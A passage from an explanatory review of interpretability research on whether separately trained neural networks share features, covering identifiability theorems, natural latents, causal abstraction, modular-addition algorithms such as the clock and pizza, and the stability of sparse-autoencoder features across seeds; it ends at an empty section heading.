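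An elementwise nonlinearity gives the neurons' own axes a special status, which researchers call a *privileged basis*. Each axis doesn't necessarily carry one recognisable property. For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties.

Tigges and colleagues, however, found sentiment directions in the *residual stream* of transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its results. No elementwise nonlinearity acts on it directly, but normalisation does. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the network typically divides the activation by its length or by a closely related quantity. Shears, unlike rotations, do not preserve length. In the example, h has length 2.24 and h′ has length 3.61, so dividing by length would give sentiment scores of 0.45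 and 0.28. Some networks also subtract the average of the coordinates, which restricts the permitted rotations to those that keep the direction (1, 1, 1, …) fixed. The learned scale factors that usually follow can be merged into the next layer's weights.

The architecture allows rotations of the residual stream but not shears, which is a reason to treat angles there as meaningful. But this reasoning applies only to networks that we could turn into one another by recoding, and two networks from separate training runs might not be related in this way.

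### When equal outputs force related activations

*Identifiability* theorems address separate training runs. They give conditions under which two models with the same outputs must have the same internal representation, except for some known transformation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved one for a family of models that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers. Each model in the family computes the probability of an output y, such as the next token, from an input x as

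p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the final activation, g(y) is the readout for y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′.

Suppose two models of this form have final activations with d entries and assign the same probability to every output for every input. Suppose also that both meet a *diversity condition*: there are d pairs of outputs for which the differences between the two outputs' readouts are linearly independent. Then a single invertible matrix A maps the first model's final activation to the second's for every input.

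The two-neuron example shows why. Dividing the probability of one token by that of another cancels the sum, and the logarithm of the result is the difference between the two readouts, multiplied by the activation. Let w be the difference between the readouts for "great" and "table", and u the difference between those for "splendid" and "table". For the activation (1, 2), these log ratios are 1 and 7. In a second model, let the same differences be (3, −4) and (1, 2). If it gives the same probabilities, its activation (a, b) must satisfy

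3a − 4b = 1 and a + 2b = 7.

The only solution is (3, 2), which is Mh. The readouts don't depend on the input, so the same matrix works for every other activation. An activation with d entries gives d unknowns, and the diversity condition supplies d independent equations. Language models should meet this condition easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and far fewer entries in its activations.

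If the conditions hold, a linear probe that predicts sentiment from one model's final activations has an exact counterpart in the other model. The angles between directions may still differ, because A, the linear map between the two models' activations, may be a shear.

Some other training objectives leave less freedom. In *contrastive* training, a network learns to give similar representations to two views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph, and different representations to unrelated things. Murphy and Brostow cite results that some objectives of this kind recover the hidden variables that generated the data up to a rotation or reflection, which would preserve angles. Those results rest on assumptions about how the data arose. Not all contrastive methods have this stronger guarantee. Roeder and colleagues' theorem covers Contrastive Predictive Coding, a method for images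 and other data, but guarantees that its representations are unique only up to an invertible linear map. Sparsity can reduce the freedom further, since under strong conditions a sparse dictionary is unique except for the order and scale of its entries.

The theorem by Roeder and colleagues does not cover activations before the final one, where most interpretability work takes place. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) tries to cover earlier layers for what its subtitle calls "minimal solutions to hard tasks". Its proof works backwards, showing that if the activations of two networks nearly match at one layer, after a map of a permitted form, then they nearly match at the layer before. The result would apply to trained language models only if they are minimal solutions, which is far from obvious.

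### When outputs are only nearly equal

No two separately trained language models give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with nearly equal outputs need not have nearly equivalent activations, at least when closeness is measured in the usual way, by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The KL divergence is zero when two models give identical probabilities. Standard training on next-token prediction minimises the KL divergence between the data and the model.

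In their counterexample, the readouts for several labels lie around a circle, and the activations for each label cluster near its readout. A second model has the labels in a different order around the circle, with each cluster moved along with its label. If the readouts are long, both models give the right label a probability close to one on every input, so their probabilities barely differ. Yet for some reorderings, no linear map takes one arrangement to the other. The two models differ mainly in the probabilities of very unlikely labels. When the right label is "truck", one model might rank "ship" second and the other "horse", but if both alternatives have a probability of one in a million, this difference adds very little to the KL divergence.

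Nielsen and colleagues built such pairs with readouts of length 3 to 18. As the length rose, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the activations, which is 1 when a linear map relates them exactly, never rose above 0.001.

They also looked for the effect in trained networks. Two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other it lay between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two networks was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the constructed pairs, because the classifiers' outputs were not close (their KL divergence was about 1.1). The researchers had also limited the final activations to two dimensions, which nearly forces ten clusters into a circle.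 In another experiment, on artificial data, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar activations, so the effect may shrink as networks grow.

Nielsen and colleagues do get a guarantee with a different measure of closeness, which compares log probabilities and so gives unlikely outputs much more weight. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2dε, on a scale where 1 means no detectable relation. For GPT2-small, with d = 768, ε would have to be below about 0.00065 for this bound to fall below 1. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were not close enough for the bound to be informative.

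A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure, the typical difference between two models' *logits*, the scores from which they compute probabilities. A small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation, provided that the logits vary enough in every direction that the model uses. The paper also shows that a small KL divergence bounds the logit distance if no output ever has a probability below some number τ. The bound is

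(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would permit a squared logit distance of about 23,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for language models.

This matters in practice for *distillation*, where engineers train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Nielsen and colleagues report that students trained to minimise KL divergence can match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of these concepts. Close agreement on likely outputs is therefore not enough to infer that two models share features. The experiments used artificial data and images, so the size of the effect in language models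 is an open question.

### Natural latents

The results so far start from a network's activations, but another approach starts from the world and looks for variables that any good model of it would have to contain. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains how the observations are related using a *latent variable*, which they don't observe directly. Alice wants a guarantee that she can compute her latent variable from Bob's, whichever one he uses.

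A *natural latent* satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, and vice versa.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

For example, a grower delivers two boxes to a shop every morning. Each day, the produce in both boxes is either all red or all green, and each box independently holds either apples or peppers. Alice's latent variable is the day's colour. It satisfies mediation, because once she knows the day is red, she learns nothing about the second box by finding apples in the first. It satisfies redundancy, because she can learn the colour by opening either box.

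Bob explains the same deliveries with a different variable, the farm that sent them. Farms 1 and 2 grow red produce and farms 3 and 4 grow green, so Alice can translate his variable into hers, red or green.

Suppose Alice's variable is the colour together with the contents of the first box. It still satisfies mediation, since knowing it leaves nothing more to learn about the first box. But it cannot be determined from the second box, so it fails redundancy, and Alice cannot work out from Bob's farm number whether the first box holds apples or peppers.

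Wentworth and Lorell prove the general result that, if both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when hers is also redundant. A variable that mediates between two observations must contain all the information they share, so if each observation alone reveals the colour, Bob's variable must contain the colour too. In the other direction, Bob could use either box itself as his latent variable, so Alice's variable must be computable from either one, which is the definition of redundancy.

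The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting which side came up more often, and then doing the same again. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is almost redundant because the batches usually agree. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, out of a possible 1 bit. Most of the error comes from coins that are nearly fair.

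These mathematical results are proved, but it is a hypothesis that the world contains useful natural latents and that trained networks represent them. Wentworth and Lorell state that a natural latent does not always exist. For example, suppose two weather forecasters each predict rain or sun and agree on 80 per cent of days. Neither forecast determines anything about the other with certainty, so the only redundant variable is a constant, and a constant cannot explain why they usually agree. An exact natural latent exists only if the two observations share some quantity that each determines with certainty, and are independent given that quantity.

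Some physical quantities, such as temperature, nearly meet both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature (redundancy), and once we know the temperature, distant chunks tell us almost nothing about one another (mediation). It is much less clear whether deception or sentiment meets them. Each half of a film review usually reveals whether the reviewer liked the film, so sentiment is roughly redundant. But the halves also share a film, a writer and a style, so sentiment alone does not mediate between them. Redundancy still allows translation in one direction, because sentiment would be a function of any variable that captured everything the two halves share. Such a variable would be enormous, and a network need not store it in one place.

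Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for why networks might learn natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between observations, so it suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest redundant variable, which helps when inputs are unreliable. These are sensible reasons to expect convergence, but nobody has proved that training produces it. Even where translation is possible, the theorem does not limit how complicated the translation may be.

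### Causal abstraction and its triviality problem

Complicated translations are a serious problem for descriptions by causal role. The most developed theory of such descriptions is *causal abstraction*, which the paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for interpretability. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's states and interventions have matching effects. Changing the network, running it and translating the result should give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

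In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a circuit that takes four binary inputs. The circuit checks whether the first two inputs are equal and whether the last two are equal, then checks whether the two answers agree. They describe a small neural network that implements the circuit. The result of the first check corresponds to a pair of hidden neurons and is "yes" when their activities are equal.

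To test the match, a researcher can run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0, where both checks give "yes" and so the final answer is "yes". The researcher then replaces the activities of that pair of neurons with those from a run where the first two inputs differ. In the circuit, the first check is now "no" and the second is still "yes", so the final answer should change to "no". Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*. The circuit's description doesn't refer to neurons. It still applies after a change of coordinates because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, an abstraction of one network is also an abstraction of any reversible recoding of it.

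The drawback of that flexibility is that a recoding can also change which algorithm we find. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that checks the first two inputs, computes the final answer directly from all four, and then copies it to the output. No step in this circuit compares only the last two inputs. Yet a reversible recoding turns it into the first circuit, because the missing check is "yes" exactly when the first check agrees with the final answer.

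Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this goes. Their *alignment map* is a reversible function that recodes each layer's activations so that every variable in the algorithm has its own set of coordinates. If the map may be arbitrarily complex, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given these assumptions:

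1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gives the correct outputs.

Under the second assumption, different inputs always produce different activations. An unrestricted map can therefore identify the input from its activation, compute the value of the algorithm's variable itself, and store that value in the right place. The third assumption ensures that, after a swap, the map can find an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The theorem covers the interventions that researchers usually perform, in which the swapped values come from other runs of the network.

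Sutter and colleagues also tested this with reversible neural networks as alignment maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then uses it to pick one. They fitted maps to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and scored each map by how often the model's output after a swap matched the algorithm's prediction. The score reached 100 per cent even for untrained, randomly initialised models. Those models break the fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem does not apply.

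Restricting the map is the obvious remedy, but every restriction requires assuming something about how networks store information. Leaving the neurons as they are requires assuming that each variable has its own neurons, and allowing only rotations and reflections of the activations requires assuming a version of the linear representation hypothesis. On a task like the four-input circuit, when the map was limited to rotations, a small trained network matched the algorithm well in its early layers but much less well in the third. This difference disappeared when the reversible networks served as the map. Whether a variable seemed easier to find in one layer than in another therefore depended on the choice of map.

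Some evidence favours the linear restriction. As the largest Pythia model learned the name task, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex map scored near 100 per cent throughout. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear representation, but admit that they cannot formally justify the inference. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the map itself may have been learning part of the task.

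Even linear maps can be too flexible. *Parasite Features* (2026) allows a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two of the resulting coordinates. This is only slightly more freedom than a rotation alone, but it was enough to find "parasite features", which pass causal tests through spurious pathways.

Another possible safeguard is to require that the map work on new cases, which would exclude maps that only memorise. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about which maps to allow are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another set. But their maps for randomly initialised models had passed a weaker test, on held-out sentences that could contain names already used in fitting. How much a successful match reveals about a network therefore depends on how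 different the new cases are from those used to fit the map.

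## Small networks whose algorithm can be worked out

Checking whether two networks satisfy the same description is easiest when researchers know how both work, and a few tasks are simple enough for them to find out. The most studied is *modular addition*, in which a network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, 9 + 5 gives 2, because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

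### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the complete algorithm that small transformers learned for modular addition. The networks treat numbers as rotations. For example, modulo 12, each unit is a turn of 30 degrees, so 5 is a turn of 150 degrees and 9 is a turn of 270. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus the 60 degrees that represent 2.

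A network does this with coordinates. It stores each number as a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle, so 5 is (−0.87, 0.5) and 9 is (0, −1). Two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(150° + 270°) = cos 150° cos 270° − sin 150° sin 270° = (−0.87)(0) − (0.5)(−1) = 0.5

sin(150° + 270°) = sin 150° cos 270° + cos 150° sin 270° = (0.5)(0) + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87

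The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87, only 0.13 lower.

Trained networks therefore use several *frequencies* at once. At frequency 5, each unit is a turn of 5 × 30 = 150 degrees. The number 2 and the sum of 5 and 9 both lie at 300 degrees, but 1 and 3 are far away. Adding the scores from the two frequencies clearly separates the right answer from the others.

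| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the *clock* algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* and found an alternative to it. The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. When they fixed the attention so that it could not do this, the network still learned to add, using what they called the *pizza* algorithm.

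A pizza network averages the two points. For 5 and 9, the average is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210 degrees, halfway between 150 and 270. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, and so 2 again. The network gets the effect of doubling from absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. If θ is the angle of one unit, the two algorithms give answer c these scores for inputs a and b:

clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

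pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre of the circle. For 5 and 9 it is 0.5, so every score is half what the clock would give. For 5 and 11, which lie opposite each other, the average is the centre and contains no information about the sum, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for such pairs.

Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59. In the network with fixed attention, once they had isolated a single frequency, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. They also measured how much the right answer's score depends on the gap between the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means it doesn't depend on the gap at all. This network scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. The two networks gave the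 same answers but seemed to use different algorithms, which looked like a counterexample to the universality hypothesis.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They analysed all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together, including neurons in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both "clock" and "pizza" networks, the input pairs formed a filled disc, which is what averaging points on a circle produces, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variance. They conclude that the pure clock circuit does not arise naturally. However, this result covers only the first layer. The two kinds of network still differ in their final scores, so they may begin in the same way and diverge later.

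### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is one example of a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, since one rearrangement followed by another is a third. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It replaces rotations with matrices:

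1. Look up a matrix for each input, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them. The matrices are chosen so that the product is ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined element.
3. Score each candidate c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix for the inverse of c and summing the diagonal of the result. The sum is largest when c = ab.

Mathematicians call a suitable assignment of matrices a representation. A representation is *irreducible* if it does not split into smaller ones. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is a different irreducible representation.

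Chughtai and colleagues tested the proposal on the 120 rearrangements. Their main network used only two irreducible representations, one of which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Together the two accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and deleting the rest did not make its predictions worse. But networks trained with other seeds used different representations, in different numbers, and learned them in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for *weak universality*, the view that networks follow shared principles, and against *strong universality*, the view that they learn the same features and circuits.

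Even the shared principle was open to dispute. Dashiell Stander and others examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and described them without matrix multiplication. In their account, the networks sort elements into *cosets*, which are equal-sized classes like the odd and even numbers. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits later work by Wu and others with unifying the two accounts.

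### One description for all the variants

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that covers clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention. It builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits one remainder problem into smaller ones. For example, because 12 = 3 × 4, we can add 5 and 9 modulo 12 by adding them modulo 3 and modulo 4. Both results are 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, so that is the answer.

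This exact method requires a modulus with suitable factors, so it doesn't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version. Each frequency narrows the answer to what they call an *approximate coset*, a set of candidates that lie close together on that frequency's circle. In the table of scores above, 1, 2 and 3 score highest at frequency 1, while 7, 2 and 9 score highest at frequency 5, so 2 is the only candidate in both sets.

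McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers, many settings and both prime and composite moduli. First-layer neurons nearly always fitted simple waves, and replacing neurons with the fitted waves often left accuracy intact. As their theory predicts, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But networks with a single hidden layer and no learned encoding of the inputs used every available frequency, and the researchers do not know why. They tested only modular addition, so their extension to all groups is a conjecture.

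Researchers can also miss a shared description by using the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network that learns modular multiplication is another clock with only a few frequencies when numbers are written as exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, so multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. These networks had seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm, because researchers had measured frequencies suited to addition.

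We can now say at what grain networks trained on modular addition agree.

| Description | Do separately trained networks share it? |
|---|---|
| The answer that scores highest | Yes, if training succeeds |
| Each frequency proposes a few candidates, and their overlap is the answer | Yes, in most of the architectures tested |
| The shape of first-layer activity at one frequency | A disc in most architectures, a doughnut surface in one that keeps the inputs apart |
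| Which frequencies the network uses | No, this varies with the seed |
| The scores of all the answers, right and wrong | Only partly |

Networks trained on modular addition will probably always differ in the frequencies they use. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for an odd prime modulus, a wide enough two-layer network can add correctly with any non-zero frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies a network ends up using to its random starting weights.

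The choice of frequency also affects the output. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks modulo 31 that differed only in their starting weights and found a correlation of 0.446 between their scores. Different frequencies are a likely reason, because they produce different near misses. For 5 + 9 modulo 12, a network that relied on frequency 1 would rank 1 and 3 just behind the right answer, while one that relied on frequency 5 would rank 7 and 9 there. The coarse description that the networks share therefore determines the right answer but not which answers rank just behind it.

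### Changing the representation and the function separately

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks simple enough for them to describe every solution to a task. A two-layer *linear* network turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. The network fits its training data as well as possible exactly when

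W₂W₁Σxx = Σyx

where Σxx records how the inputs vary together and Σyx how the target outputs vary with the inputs. Both come from the data alone. The equation constrains only the product of the two weight matrices, so we can change W₁ freely within wide limits if W₂ compensates.

In the smallest case, each layer has one weight and the equation reduces to W₂W₁ = 4. The weights could be W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 4, or both could be 2. For an input of 1, the hidden activity is 1 in the first network and 2 in the second, and both output 4. With more neurons, the hidden activity can vary far more. In a task about the positions of items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the hidden activity for the items formed the shape of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy. If W₂ in the second network is changed to −2, the hidden activity is still 2 but the output is −4, so a description of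 the hidden layer alone does not determine what the network does.

Requiring a network to tolerate noise in its weights removes most of this freedom. Suppose noise shifts each weight by a small amount e. With weights 1 and 4, a shift in W₁ changes the output by 4e and a shift in W₂ changes it by e, so the squared errors add up to 17e². With weights 2 and 2, the total is 8e². Braun and colleagues proved more generally that tolerance to weight noise selects solutions whose hidden activity is unique up to rotation and reflection. The data then determine the distances between hidden activations, the quantities Laakso and Cottrell compared. Neither good performance on new data nor tolerance to noise in the inputs has this effect.

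The freedom extends to nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on pictures of handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 training pictures into an image of two elephants without changing the digit it predicted for any picture in the training set. But these alternatives were constructed deliberately, whereas ordinary training from small weights had first produced hidden activity that reflected the digit classes. Networks that arise in practice may therefore be much more alike than the theorems require.

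### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks produced by two search procedures. Each network draws one image by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour, so the finished image shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden neuron's activity across all the pixels also forms an image, so researchers can look at every step of the computation.

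One network, which generates an image of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. Users had arrived at the skull without aiming for one. Kumar and colleagues converted the network into a standard layered form, then trained a second network with the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce effectively identical images.

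Inside the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained copy is a patchwork in which symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or close an eye, while in the copy it distorts the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's representation *unified and factored* and the copy's *fractured and entangled*.

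There is good evidence that the copy does not simply contain the same tidy features in rotated coordinates. Kumar and colleagues checked other coordinates and also moved many weights at once in random directions, and the copy's skull still broke up. But the study is small, with three images analysed in depth, and the researchers judged the internal images by eye. They also compared two very different search procedures, so the study does not show how much two ordinary training runs would differ.

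These networks give the same output for every input but respond differently when their weights change. This matters for shared descriptions because further training changes weights, so a full record of what a network does now may not show how it will learn. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up that also uses Picbreeder networks, studies one such difference, the loss of old skills during new training.

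### Many explanations of one network

The difficulty so far has been that different networks have different internals. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) instead counts how many explanations a single network allows. Its example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first listed every *circuit*, a part of the network that still computes XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed every way to label its neurons as logic gates that fit their activity. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

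One neuron can have several labels. Suppose its activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count activity above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we raise the threshold to 0.7.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to search for them in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Sutter and colleagues had shown that causal tests become trivial when the maps between network and algorithm are unrestricted, but the maps here only assigned logical values to small groups of neurons.

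As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Many of these probably differ only in minor ways, such as whether they include a connection that has little effect. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out. They add that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control the network. But someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs a reason to prefer one explanation, and the usual tests don't provide that reason.

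### What carries over to large models

The existence results also apply to large networks. In any network with ordinary hidden neurons, we can replace a neuron with two identical copies, each with half the original's outgoing weights, without changing any output. So a large language model's behavior doesn't determine its fine-grained internal description either. How much two normally trained models differ internally is a separate, empirical question.

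The agreement found in modular addition is a weaker guide because the task has exact rules and a symmetry that suits rotation, and researchers can check every input. Periodic features also appear in somewhat richer settings, but these tasks still rely on modular addition. *Assign and Add* (2026) found a neuron that almost perfectly matched the theoretical wave in a model that had to combine variable assignment with addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features in a model that adds numbers shown as images. When large language models do ordinary arithmetic, they often use several rules of thumb, according to research that Kumar and colleagues cite. For example, a version of Claude added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the sum of two rough values.

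Kumar and colleagues suspect that fractured internals are common in large models. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in three trials out of three, but always counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. They infer that it used different mechanisms for stationery and for animals. The evidence is weak, because a single counting mechanism that handled some nouns badly would make the same mistake. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but its internals could still be fractured, since the skull networks produced correct output with either kind of internals.

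The XOR results don't show how many valid explanations a language model would have. Larger networks had more, but networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, and language models are both larger and trained on far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple valid explanations to disappear at scale should explain why.

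Large networks may behave differently. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) predict a theory that describes coarse, aggregate properties of realistic networks but fails in many small or handcrafted cases. If they are right, large models could share regularities that XOR networks lack, but the theory would not describe what a particular feature does in a particular model.

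## Matching individual features across training runs and models

Nobody can yet write down the full algorithm of a large language model, so researchers cannot compare two models the way they compared networks for modular addition. Instead, they compare lists of features, usually the dictionaries that SAEs learn. How to interpret a failed match depends on what differed between the two runs.

| What differs | What a failed match can mean |
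|---|---|
| Only the seed of the SAE | The same network's activations allow more than one list of features |
| The seed of the network | The same, or the two networks represent different things |
| The architecture | Either of these, or the architecture favours different features |

Retraining only the SAE tests whether a single network has a determinate list of features, which is a more basic question than universality. Researchers often cite all three comparisons as evidence about universality, but this one cannot show whether two networks have the same features.

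### How to match two dictionaries

An SAE has two vectors for each feature. The *encoder vector* determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation, and the *decoder vector* is the direction that the SAE adds when it rebuilds the activation. As with neurons, the numbering of the features is arbitrary.

Two SAEs trained on the same layer share a coordinate system, so researchers can compare their vectors directly. They usually count two vectors as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Such a match is unlikely to arise by chance, because in 768 dimensions even the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given vector would usually have a cosine below 0.2 with it. Matched vectors can still differ substantially, since at a cosine of 0.7 the component of one along the other accounts for only about half of its squared length.

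Researchers also need a rule for choosing which features to compare. Suppose run A has features for "dog" and "puppy", run B has features for "dog" and "Tuesday", and the cosines between the two runs' features are as follows.

| | B: "dog" | B: "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| **A: "dog"** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **A: "puppy"** | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Under the *nearest-neighbour* rule, both of A's features have a match, because each has a cosine above 0.7 with B's "dog". *One-to-one assignment* pairs every feature in A with a different feature in B to maximize the sum of the cosines. Here it pairs "dog" with "dog" and "puppy" with "Tuesday", for a total of 1.1 rather than 0.9. The second pair falls below the threshold, so only half of A's features have a match. The *mutual nearest-neighbour* rule also matches only half of A's features, because B's "dog" is closer to A's "dog" than to "puppy".

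### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer

In the largest study of SAE seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's layer 7 activations. Each was a *TopK* SAE with 16,384 features that used the 64 most active ones to rebuild each activation. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights.

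Gerasimov and colleagues took one SAE as the anchor and gave each of its features a reappearance score, the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it scored at least 0.95, which requires a match in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs, and unstable if it scored at most 0.05, which allows matches in at most 4.

The average score was about 0.75. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The paper gives two sets of figures for what appears to be the same setting. In one, 52 per cent of features are stable and 10 per cent unstable; in the other, 45 per cent are stable and 8 per cent unstable. That leaves 38 or 47 per cent of features between the cutoffs, so the features do not divide cleanly into two groups.

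The unstable features were active less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones) and tended to respond to spelling. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature. According to these explanations, a typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tor", while a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the explanations of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 could classify features as stable or unstable with 88 per cent accuracy.

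Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features contribute by deleting randomly chosen features of each kind from the SAE's reconstruction. They measured how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction still captured, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reconstruction was put back into it. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Even at that ratio, deleting unstable features did little harm, much less than deleting stable ones. Both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that mattered only in rare situations would hardly affect them.

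### Different features in the same subspace

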